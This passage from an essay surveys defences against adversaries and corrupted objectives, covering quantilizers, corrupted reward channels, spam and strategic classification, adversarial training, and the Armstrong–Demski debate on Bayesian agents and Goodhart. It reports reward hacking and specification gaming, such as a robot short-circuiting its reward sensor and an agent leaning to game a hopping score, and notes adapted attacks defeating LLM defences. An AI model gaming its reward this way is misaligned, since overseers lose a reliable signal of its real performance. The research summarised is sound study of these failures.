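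Repetition also weakens the protection, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. With a 1% risk per choice, the chance of at least one harmful action in 100 independent choices is 63%. Harm that requires a particular combination of choices is a greater problem, because the factors for each choice multiply. For three separate choices with q at 1%, the limit on the probability of a harmful combination rises from 100 times its base probability to a million times. An opponent like the one that beat KataGo could exploit this, because its attack needs a long series of harmless-looking moves. Quantilizing over whole plans would keep the factor at 100, but the agent would then need a trustworthy distribution over those plans.

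Chatbot developers usually keep a system close to its starting point with a penalty on KL divergence, which constrains the average change across answers but does not cap how much more likely any one answer can become. If a disastrous answer has a base probability of one in a million, a chatbot that gives it 10% of the time and otherwise behaves as before has a KL divergence of only about 1.1 from the original. A quantilizer with q at 1% can have a divergence of up to 4.6, yet it gives this answer at most once in 10,000 responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a KL penalty does not prevent failure when reward errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme errors much more common than under a normal distribution.

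Taking the best of N sampled answers also limits how much more likely any answer can become, but only to N times its original probability. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) simulated a system that filters outputs for safety and then chooses the one with the highest score. When score errors had a much heavier tail for unsafe outputs than for safe ones, the system almost always chose an unsafe output that had passed the filter when given 8,192 samples. When the tails were equal, it had stopped choosing unsafe outputs by 32 samples.

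Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simple games without adversaries, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. In each game, an agent that maximised a flawed score did badly at the real task. One was supposed to hop forwards, but the score rewarded leaning, so it leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games. But they clearly outperformed plain imitation of the recordings only in the hopping game, with q at 1%, and did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey notes that the quantilizers had only a sample of human play and could only approximate the intended distribution.

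### Corrupted reward signals

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) compares Bayesian averaging, randomisation and better data in one model. An agent moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1, but the reward it observes may be false. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The researchers measure an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the true rewards.

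If there is no limit on how the observed rewards can be corrupted, no agent can do well in every case. For any world, there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 1 per step, and the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other.

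Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by limiting how many states could be corrupt, letting the agent reach any state and stay there, and assuming that high true rewards were common. A Bayesian agent that treated observed rewards only as evidence about true rewards could still have a regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

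The Bayesian agent visits every state and then stays in the one with the highest posterior mean. In one of the worlds that fit its observations, that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward of all. The agent would see nothing there to reveal the mistake, so it never leaves. The guarantee for posterior means still holds on average, but regret here is measured in the worst world, and an adversary who knows which state the agent prefers may be able to bring that world about.

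A quantilizing agent does much better under the same assumptions. It picks a state at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. Suppose 0.1% of the states are corrupt and the threshold is 0.968. At least 3.2% of the states then qualify, so the agent has at most about a 3.2% chance of picking a corrupt one. Its expected true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, so its regret is at most about 0.06.

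Randomising helps when the corrupt states coincide with the states the agent prefers, as they do if an adversary has placed them. It would gain nothing if the corrupt states were scattered at random. Everitt and colleagues compare randomising to shuffling a list before running Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on most lists but very slow on a few. The shuffle protects against anyone who deliberately supplies a slow list.

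The agent also has to randomise over the right things. If 99 actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to an honest state, picking an action at random leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time, while picking one of the two states at random leads there half the time. Likewise, a shopping agent should pick a random seller rather than a random listing, because one seller can post 99 listings.

The researchers illustrated these results on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile gave an observed reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and between one and four goal tiles were worth 0.9. The rest were worth 0.1. The table shows the average true reward for Q-learning, a standard method that pursues observed reward, and for two quantilizing agents:

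| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The Q-learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers did far better when there were several good tiles, but their results varied widely from run to run, because an agent that drew the corrupt tile stayed on it.

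Independent evidence can remove the problem altogether. The robot in the shower has only the shower's own reading. If it could ask somebody in the kitchen about the value of standing in the shower, or learn about it from stories, it could check that reading. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn a state's true reward from a single report it knows to be safe. Otherwise, if at most k sources are corrupt, it needs reports from 2k + 1 sources, so that the uncorrupted ones form a majority. With this evidence, the Bayesian agent that failed earlier succeeds, and its regret per step falls towards zero, because it now has information that averaging over its uncertainty could not provide.

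Five reviews are enough to establish whether a washing machine is safe if its manufacturer can bribe at most two reviewers, but if it can bribe three, most of the reviews the program sees may again be false.

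## What does it take to model the adversary?

An agent that suspects interference can try to work out what the other party did and correct for it. This requires an adversary model, an explicit account of what the adversary wants, knows and can do, and what it gives up by making each move. The market maker in Glosten and Milgrom's work used a simple one, which assumed that a fixed fraction of customers knew the stock's true value. Machine-learning researchers have built more detailed models, mostly to protect spam filters and image classifiers. These can restore much of the accuracy lost to an attack if the attacker behaves roughly as the designers assumed.

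### What goes into the model

Suppose the washing-machine program comes across a machine that scores 9, and 5% of manufacturers are willing to omit a safety cut-off. An honest manufacturer produces a machine that scores this well 2% of the time. A dishonest one that knows the scoring rule designs for it and succeeds 80% of the time. Among machines that score 9, the share without a cut-off is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 68%.

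If dishonest manufacturers did not know the rule and reached 9 no more often than honest ones, the share would be 5%. The program evaluates the same machine in both cases, and only its assumption about what the manufacturer knows differs.

The 80% figure also depends on assumptions about the manufacturer's goals, abilities and costs: that it wants to make the sale cheaply rather than cause an accident, that it can alter the design, and that the redesign costs less than the sale brings in. A manufacturer with plenty of other customers might not bother to redesign the product.

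### A spam filter that anticipates the spammer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, built such a model for email. Their filter uses naive Bayes, a method that learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the evidence as if words occurred independently. The spammer gains when a message gets through and pays for each change to it. The two sides move in turn:

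1. The filter learns from mail that nobody has tampered with.
2. For each message the filter would block, the spammer finds the cheapest changes that would get it through, and makes them if they cost less than the gain.
3. The filter works out which original messages the spammer would have turned into the one it now sees, and decides again.

If x′ is the message the filter sees, the third step replaces the old probability of x′ among spam with

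P(x′ | spam, after the attack) = Σ P(x | spam),

where the sum covers every original x that the spammer would send as x′, including any it would leave unchanged.

Imagine 1,000 messages, of which 200 are spam:

| Words in the message | Legitimate | Spam before the attack | Spam after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cheap" only | 1 | 198 | 0 |
| "Cheap" and "syntax" | 10 | 2 | 200 |
| Neither | 789 | 0 | 0 |

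In one of their settings, the filter gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for letting spam through and loses 10 for blocking a legitimate message, so it should block a type of message only if spam outnumbers legitimate mail by more than 5.5 to 1. At first it blocks messages with only "cheap" and passes those with both "cheap" and "syntax". The spammer then adds "syntax" to the other 198 advertisements. When the filter recalculates, it finds 200 spam messages with both words for every 10 legitimate ones, so it blocks messages of that type.

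Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the filter designed to anticipate the spammer missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the second filter missed 164.

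Anticipating added words also removed the ordinary filter's two false alarms. The example shows how this can happen. After the attack, the adversary-aware filter lets through the one legitimate message that contains only "cheap", because it is built on the assumption that every spammer would have added "syntax".

That assumption is also a weakness, because a spammer who sends the original advertisement unchanged now gets through. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter's score alternated between two values and never settled. Words the spammer added came to indicate spam, so the spammer dropped them, which made them look innocent again. The filter that anticipated the spammer still beat the ordinary one in every round.

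The method also assumes that each side knows the other's costs and gains, which *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) calls unrealistic in security. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) objects that the method has each player adapt only once. That paper instead looks for an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy, and finds that the defender needs to randomise, as in the inspection game.

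### A threshold that allows for gaming

A designer can also allow for people's responses before announcing a rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) analyses a game in which the designer publishes a rule and people then change their features if doing so leaves them better off. The designer wants to classify them by their original features. Because the designer has already assumed that everyone knows the rule, the method does not rely on secrecy, which Hardt and colleagues consider unreliable.

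Their opening example is a school that uses the number of books in a pupil's home to predict success. Suppose the school wants to admit pupils with more than 100 books at home, and the number of books per home is spread evenly between 0 and 200. A place is worth 200 to every family and a book costs 5, so a family will buy up to 40 books to get their child in.

If the school announces a threshold of 100, families with between 60 and 100 books buy enough to reach it, and the school wrongly admits 20% of all applicants. If it announces 140 instead, only families that already have more than 100 books find it worthwhile to make up the difference. The school then admits exactly the pupils it wanted. In general,

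announced threshold = intended threshold + (value of acceptance / cost per unit).

Hardt and colleagues prove that no rule beats a suitable threshold of this kind when each position takes a set amount of resources to reach and moving up takes the difference. In their tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their approach outperformed a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed amounts were somewhat wrong.

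Because of the higher threshold, deserving families with between 100 and 140 books, a fifth of all families, buy an average of 20 more books each, at a cost of 100. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that the best rule for the institution can heavily burden the people it classifies.

The school also has to know what books cost. If the price is really 2.50, families will buy up to 80 books, and the threshold of 140 wrongly admits 20% of applicants, as many as if the school had ignored gaming. If the price is 10, the school wrongly rejects 10%. In an experiment on spam data, *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) found that accuracy fell from 81% to about 54% for a classifier that did not account for gaming, where guessing would score 50%. A classifier that accounted for it using the correct costs scored about 80%.

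Differences between families limit how accurate any threshold can be. Suppose half the families value a place at 400 and will buy up to 80 books, while the other half will still buy up to 40. A threshold of 140 wrongly admits a fifth of the first group, and a threshold of 180 wrongly rejects a fifth of the second. Either way the school misjudges 10% of applicants, and no other threshold does better.

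*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the model to people who want different outcomes. It also criticises the assumption that moving between any two positions is free in at least one direction. This may hold for owning books, which can be given away for free, but it fails for moving house, which costs money in both directions. Hardt and colleagues show that with more general costs, even a nearly optimal rule is computationally hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a locally optimal rule is also hard.

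### Training against the worst change

The designer of an image classifier may have no idea who will attack it or why. Adversarial training avoids the question by assuming that the attacker will make the most damaging change it can. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

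Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label and L is the network's error. S is the set of changes δ the attacker may make, such as shifting each pixel by at most 8/255. For each training image, the method uses PGD, the repeated-step attack described earlier, to find a change that causes a large error. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image.

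A network with almost no error under every change in S would resist every attack in S, whatever the attacker wanted. But PGD only approximates the worst change. The protection also may not extend beyond S. On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply soon after the changes exceeded the size used in training.

The gain was large within the limits. The digit classifier was 98.8% accurate on unaltered images and 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack, with shifts of up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of object images, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%, with shifts of up to 8/255. At the same attack sizes, Feng and colleagues' ordinary networks were about 1% accurate on digits and 5% accurate on CIFAR-10.

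The attack used in training has to be strong enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on large one-step attacks, the networks learned to handle those attacks but had no resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many steps.

Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. In the earlier linear example, an attacker could change the score by 5 by shifting 10,000 measurements slightly. If a typical image is on the correct side of the boundary by 4, the attack succeeds. If a model uses only 1,000 of those measurements, with weights of the same size, the attacker can change its score by only 0.5. The attack then fails on a typical image that is on the correct side by 1, but the model ignores nine tenths of the evidence and will make more mistakes on unaltered images.

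Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this loss of accuracy on unaltered images for 186 published models. The 98 CIFAR-10 models that defend against shifts of up to 8/255 average 53.4% accuracy under attack. The most robust one reaches 75.3%, and its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, defended models average 17.9 percentage points below the best undefended model on unaltered images. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, and the gap is 8.5 points when defended models are compared with undefended networks of matching design.

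*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still works in tests but scales poorly to large models and does not generalize to other kinds of attack. Bukharin and colleagues used the same idea to repair reward models, although they had no precise set S to defend.

Defining S is harder for a value estimate than for photographs. People agree that a photograph of a cat still shows a cat when its pixels are slightly brighter, so the designer knows the correct label for the altered image. But a small change to a product may really make it better or worse. If the washing-machine program assumed the worst about every feature it could not observe, it would never buy anything.

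### Putting probabilities on the attacker

Adversarial risk analysis treats the attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), Ríos Insua and colleagues introduced it in 2009 because game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs, and conventional risk analysis cannot represent an opponent who thinks strategically. Researchers have since applied the method to piracy, counter-terrorism and computer security.

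The spam example shows why uncertainty can help. Suppose the filter is designed on the assumption that spammers add "syntax" to 80% of the advertisements that contain only "cheap" and send the rest unchanged. Under that assumption, spam outnumbers legitimate mail by about 16 to 1 among messages with both words and by about 40 to 1 among those with only "cheap". The filter blocks both types, so the unchanged advertisement no longer gets through. The 80% estimate can be rough, because any share between about 27% and 97% leads to the same decisions. However, the filter also blocks 11 of the 800 legitimate messages.

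Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, turned this reasoning into a general procedure:

1. Draw a possible original input from a model of untampered data.
2. Draw possible goals and beliefs for the attacker.
3. Calculate how an attacker with those goals and beliefs would alter the input.
4. Keep the original if the result matches what the defender observed, or comes close to it. Otherwise, discard it and start again.

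The remaining originals show what the attacker probably started with, and the defender averages its predictions over them. In one application, malware detection, changing one of a program's 76 features reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy from 69% to 53%, and changing up to four reduced it to 42%.

The attacker's beliefs are the hardest part to model. The attacker's choice depends on what it expects the classifier to do, which depends on the classifier's assumptions about the attacker. Gallego and colleagues suggest stopping this regress early by centring the attacker's beliefs on the classifier's own probabilities, averaged over possible original inputs, and adding some uncertainty. An attacker that reasons one step further may not fit the model.

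The four approaches make different assumptions:

| Approach | Attacker's goal | What the attacker knows | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | Getting spam through, at a known gain | The original filter, but not that it will adapt | A known cost for each change |
| Hardt and colleagues | Acceptance, at a known gain | The published rule | A known cost for each change |
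| Mądry and colleagues | The largest possible error | Everything about the network | A fixed set of permitted changes |
| Gallego and colleagues | Uncertain, with a probability for each possibility | Uncertain, with a probability for each possibility | A set of plausible changes |

A test can understate how hard it is to handle uncertainty about an adversary's goals. In a spam experiment on 4,601 emails, *Adversarial classification* (2018) gave the filter a distribution for how much a spammer loses when caught, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of only 0.1. The simulated spammer's true loss was exactly 5, so the filter had very little uncertainty to handle, although the study also examined spammers that departed from its assumptions. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) combines uncertainty about the attacker's payoff with a randomised classifier,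 which can also learn over repeated attacks with little regret.

### Inferring the original input

In October 2025, Arce and colleagues extended this approach from classification to Bayesian predictions in general. Let x be the original input, x′ the input the model receives and θ one of the models in the posterior. The attacker turns x into x′ with probability p(x′ | x, θ), which can depend on θ because the attacker may know the model. Bayes' rule then gives

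p(x | x′, θ) = p(x′ | x, θ) p(x) / Σ p(x′ | z, θ) p(z),

where the sum covers every possible original z. To predict an outcome y, the defence averages over the possible originals and then over the models:

p(y | x′, D) ≈ E[ Σ p(y | x, θ) p(x | x′, θ) ],

where the sum covers the possible originals x and E averages over models θ drawn from the posterior given the data D.

An expected utility can weight each possible value of a wine by its probability given the winery's report. Suppose a winery submits measurements that would make a wine worth 3. Only 1% of wines are this good, and their wineries report them honestly. The other 99% are worth 1.4, and 5% of their wineries would falsely submit the same measurements. The chance that the report is honest is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. The rating agency should therefore value the wine at 0.17 × 3 + 0.83 × 1.4, or about 1.67.

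Arce and colleagues use examples from the training data as the possible originals. Their offline version gives every sampled model equal weight, as in the formula above. The online version also learns from x′ and gives more weight to the models that explain it better.

Researchers also built defences into training by exposing the model to simulated attackers. One defence mixed random noise with one-step attacks that had three different aims. Another used a second neural network that learned to produce damaging changes while the model learned to resist them.

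The table shows results for handwritten digits and wine quality. The attack is PGD with 50 steps, and it can move each input a total distance of 2:

| Defence | Digits: accuracy without attack | Digits: accuracy under attack | Wine: error without attack | Wine: error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 15.19 |
| Standard adversarial training on one-step attacks | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 6.46 |
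| Mixture of modelled attackers | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.09 |
| Learned adversary | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Offline inference of the original | 0.87 | 0.77 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| Online inference of the original | 0.89 | 0.81 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The wine figures are root-mean-square errors, which measure the typical size of a mistake. The quality scores in the data run only from 3 to 8, so the undefended model's predictions under attack were useless.

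Online inference did best on attacked digits, but it was less accurate than the undefended model when there was no attack. On wine, its error was about the same with and without an attack, and nearly 50% higher than the undefended model's when there was no attack. An agent that rarely meets an adversary might therefore do better with one of the defences built into training.

Online inference is also slow, taking about 2.5 seconds per digit compared with 1.6 milliseconds for ordinary prediction, even with only five sampled models and 100 training images. On digits, training against the mixture took about twice as long as ordinary training, but prediction was as fast as before.

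### Attackers that do not fit the model

The comparison with adversarial training is less impressive than it looks. The standard version in the table learned only from one-step attacks, and Mądry and colleagues had already found such training inadequate against PGD when the changes are large. Arce and colleagues do not report results for a network trained on repeated-step attacks, the obvious comparison. Adding noise to the one-step attacks raised accuracy under PGD from 0.14 to 0.67, so random variation seems to help.

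The networks were also very small. The digit classifier had two convolutional layers, and the wine model had two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The test attacks were designed either to cause errors or to raise the model's uncertainty, and the mixture had prepared the model for both. Arce and colleagues tested only the model's predictions and left decisions based on them to future work, so there is not yet direct evidence that their defence protects an agent's choices.

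Attackers who study a defence before attacking it are a more serious problem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes a decade in which researchers repeatedly broke published defences by adapting their attacks to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adapted attacks also fully or substantially defeated 12 well-known defences for language models.

The wine example shows how an attacker can exploit the adversary model itself. The agency reduced its valuation to 1.67 because it thought that 5% of ordinary wineries would submit those false measurements. If it had put that share at 0.1%, it would have considered the report 91% likely to be honest and valued the wine at about 2.86. A winery that knows the agency's model can therefore look for false measurements that score highly but that the agency thinks no cheat would choose. The agency can add this strategy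 to its model, but the winery can then search for measurements that look honest under the revised model.

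## Would an ideal Bayesian already allow for adversaries?

In principle, an ideal Bayesian would already allow for adversaries. Adversaries are part of the world, so a complete prior gives some probability to everything a dishonest winery or manufacturer might do, including searching for reports that look honest. An agent with such a prior would need no special rule against adversaries, because maximising expected utility would make it cautious wherever caution is worthwhile. But an agent smaller than its world cannot have such a prior, because it cannot represent everything in that world, and an adversary that knows the agent's beliefs can look for possibilities the agent has left out.

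Several of the defences described so far support the objection. The market maker who sets separate buying and selling prices, the agent that treats an offer as evidence, and the classifier that infers an original input all apply Bayes' rule to a better model and still use expected utility. On this view, when an agent loses to an adversary, the fault is in its prior rather than in averaging over uncertainty.

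### A robot that allows for its designers' mistakes

Stuart Armstrong made a strong version of this claim in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019). In his example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses 1 point per turn. Its designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby. The robot then avoids the baby and crushes some vases, which the designers also valued but forgot to mention.

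Armstrong's remedy is to treat the baby as one example of the things people value. From other examples, the robot estimates that people value about one in six types of object, and that each of these is worth a tenth as much as a baby. Its best route now loses 9 points for time and crushes two unknown objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3. The robot can also correct for its designers' overconfidence. Suppose they first say that one object in twelve matters, then one in nine, then one in six, but would say one in three in hindsight. A robot that notices this pattern can go straight to one in three, and it then risks crushing only one object.

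Armstrong concludes that if the designers account properly for all their uncertainty, no Goodhart problem remains. He doubts they can fully do this, because people may have kinds of uncertainty that nobody has thought of and the robot's model cannot include.

The claim was also mainly about the goal designers give a robot, not about outside adversaries. Armstrong distinguishes the robot from an employee or manager whose goals differ from the employer's. Designers can build their uncertainty into the robot's own goal, but giving a complicated goal to a manager who knows more than the employer only creates more ways to misbehave. His earlier post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* describes an agent that divides a budget among five variables people are known to value and 1,000 others, of which 100 also matter. Allowing for the unknown 100 stops the agent from spending everything on the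 five. When a commenter asked how the model deals with adversarial agents, the reply was "It doesn't, not really."

### Demski's reply

Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, answered that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. If the true situation is a random draw from the agent's prior, the agent has already modelled adversaries correctly and should maximise expected utility. But the agent is a small part of a world that is far more complicated than any distribution the agent can write down.

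A weaker assumption, called realizability, is that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Many guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on it. Without it, an agent's beliefs may never settle, however much evidence it sees.

Even realizability does not ensure that the agent chooses a plan that is good under the correct hypothesis. Suppose the correct utility function has a weight of 40% and several wrong ones share the other 60%. A balanced plan scores 0.5 under every function. A second plan scores 1 under all the wrong functions and 0 under the correct one, so its average is 0.6 and the agent prefers it. A manufacturer that knows the weights could design a product like the second plan. Demski points out that, without further assumptions, only a weight above one half guarantees that the correct function has any influence on the choice.

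Armstrong replied in the comments that this worst case requires the correct utility to be roughly linear in resources. If people would suffer a steep loss when something essential disappears, the agent should include that in its hypotheses. In the example, a score of −2 instead of 0 under the correct function would reduce the second plan's average to −0.2, and the agent would reject it. He also agreed that his approach needs realizability, and hoped to ensure that the correct utility function is among the hypotheses by defining it as the output of a procedure for working out people's preferences. Demski preferred methods that do not need this assumption, partly because people may not have an exact utility function. They agreed that adding information about uncertainty reduces Goodhart problems, but Demski was unsure whether it could remove them.

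Another commenter argued that an agent would ask its overseer about any plan that was very bad under a plausible hypothesis. Demski answered that asking has drawbacks, so at some point the agent will stop asking and accept a plan that is bad under one hypothesis because it does well under the others. The agent could instead multiply the scores together, using the weights as exponents. The second plan would then score 0, because one hypothesis gives it a 0. But a rival could easily block a good option under this rule by getting the agent to put a little weight on a hypothesis that scores it at 0.

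Demski also recommends calibration, which means correcting estimates that experience shows to be too high or too low. If options scored above 0.99 have turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated agent lowers its estimates for such options. This requires a record of similar mistakes, but an adversary can offer a kind of option the agent has rarely seen. Demski thinks an agent seems to need randomised choices against adversaries. He accepts that game theory falls more or less within Bayesian thinking, but says the simple argument from uncertainty leaves it out.

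Armstrong and Demski therefore disagree mainly about whether an agent could have a perfect prior, and less about what such a prior would achieve. Having one is hardest when the agent must predict another agent that is trying to predict it.

### A grain of truth

If two players each run a program, player 1 could try to predict player 2 by simulating player 2's program. But that program may simulate player 1's program in turn, and so on without end. A Bayesian player avoids the simulation by starting with a prior over the other player's possible strategies and updating it based on what the other player does.

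In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) worked out when this succeeds in a game that two or more players repeat forever. Each player knows its own payoffs and plays a best response to its beliefs. With two players, each must give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is using, a condition called a grain of truth. Kalai and Lehrer prove that the players then eventually predict the course of the game accurately and play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

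For example, two traders can deal honestly or cheat in each round. Both get 3 points if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each trader believes the other will be honest until some unknown round, or until somebody cheats, and will cheat from then on. If Ann is sure Bob will start cheating in round 10, she does best to start in round 9. Her strategy then has the form Bob considered possible, so his beliefs contained a grain of truth as long as he gave some probability to round 9.

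Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the example is fragile. If the traders also consider tit for tat, a strategy that copies the other's last move, the best response may no longer be among the strategies they consider. A Bayesian usually has to be more powerful than whatever it models, and two players cannot each be more powerful than the other.

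Even a grain of truth gives only long-run protection. If a buyer gives a seller's true strategy a 1% probability, the buyer's overall forecast gives any sequence of events at least 1% of the probability that the true strategy gives it. The buyer's total excess error is then at most log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, where one bit is the error from giving 50% to something that was certain to happen. That is small over thousands of sales. But suppose the strategy is to deliver ten good machines and then a dangerous one. The first ten deliveries look the same as an honest seller's, so the buyer still gives the strategy about 1% when the dangerous machine arrives. Real dealings also end, and *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, by Sandroni and Werlang, shows that a grain of truth does not ensure even approximate equilibrium in games of long but finite length.

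### Players who cannot learn to predict each other

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, describe a simple game in which learning fails. Each day, A and B both show one side of a penny. A wins a prize if the sides match, and B wins one if they differ. The prizes are snacks and drinks, and neither player knows how much the other likes them. If the players care only about the current day, the argument runs as follows:

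1. Suppose A confidently predicts tails. A then plays tails for certain. If B predicts this, B plays heads, so A's prediction was wrong.
2. For both to predict well, at least one of them must therefore choose at random.
3. A rational player chooses at random only if both sides have exactly the same expected value.
4. If B gives A a 12.7% chance of playing heads, B's values for the four possible outcomes would have to balance exactly at 12.7%. If B's tastes are a random draw from a continuous range, the probability of this is zero.

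Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead. In some games, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever beliefs or learning methods the players use. Their play also does not approach a Nash equilibrium, although the long-run averages of their play may look like an equilibrium to an observer.

The result also applies to an adversary that can learn about the agent only by watching its behavior. An adversary that can read or query the agent's estimate has a much easier task.

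### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found a large class of strategies in which every player's beliefs can contain a grain of truth. They use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves query it. Given a program and a probability p, the oracle returns yes if the program's probability of outputting 1 is above p and no if it is below p. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

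This freedom avoids a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Neither a definite yes nor a definite no would be correct. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly one half and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

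The class consists of every strategy that a program can carry out with the oracle's help. It includes all ordinary computable strategies and the best responses of Bayesian players who consider the whole class. Two such players can therefore each give positive probability to the other's actual strategy.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues write that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they provide one. They also explain why Foster and Young's result does not apply. Players in this class cannot have payoffs that vary by arbitrary real numbers, and the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value, so rational players can randomise.

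The solution has several limits:

- No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. A program can produce approximations that approach one, but it cannot tell how close it has come.
- Convergence for Bayesian players requires them to know the game. In one example, two players do not know that they are playing matching pennies, and each has a prior that predicts disaster after any change of habit. One plays heads, heads, tails over and over, and the other always plays heads. The second player wins a third of the time and never tries the sequence that would win every round.
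- Players can avoid this trap with Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis from its posterior, acts on it for a while and then draws again. But the players may reach a bad equilibrium. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that two such players may still end up always cheating each other in a game like the traders'.
- All the players must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture.

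The last limit matters most here because an adversary has no reason to share an oracle with its victim. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach to agents that are part of the world they model, but it also relies on reflective oracles. These results show that consistent mutual beliefs are possible, but not how a real agent could obtain them.

### The least favourable prior

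An agent that cannot predict an adversary could prepare for the worst instead. Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) argues against doing this as a general policy. If designers have a good reason to maximise the worst score across several utility functions, they can build that reason into a Bayesian average, which can also weigh it against other gains. A commenter objected that if an opponent plants landmines where the agent is most likely to drive, the agent has to look for the worst distribution of mines, because the opponent will choose that one.

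A small example shows how far both are right. A driver can take a short road, which takes 1 hour, or a long one, which takes 3. An opponent has one mine, which adds 8 hours, and wants to cause as much delay as possible:

| Driver's choice | Mine on the short road | Mine on the long road |
|---|---|---|
| Short road | 9 hours | 1 hour |
| Long road | 3 hours | 11 hours |

If the driver tosses a fair coin, the expected time is 6 hours wherever the mine is. The opponent can also randomise, putting the mine on the short road with probability q. The short road then takes 1 + 8q hours on average and the long road takes 11 − 8q. Both averages are 6 hours when q = 62.5%. The driver can therefore guarantee an average of 6 hours, and the opponent can prevent anything better.

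Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that the two figures always match in games of this kind. If p is the driver's probability of taking the short road and L is the expected time, then

min over p of max over q of L(p, q) = max over q of min over p of L(p, q).

The theorem requires that one side's loss is the other's gain, that each has finitely many options, and that both can randomise without the other seeing the outcome first. Statisticians call the opponent's best q the least favourable prior. A Bayesian driver with this prior expects either road to take 6 hours, so tossing the coin, which is the best choice under worst-case reasoning, is also a best response under Bayesian reasoning.

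But the driver finds this prior by solving the game, and most other priors lead to trouble if the opponent knows them:

| Driver's belief that the mine is on the short road | Choice | Time the driver expects | Time if the opponent anticipates the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Short road | 5 hours | 9 hours |
| 62.5% | Either road, or a coin toss | 6 hours | 9, 11 or 6 hours |
| 70% | Long road | 5.4 hours | 11 hours |

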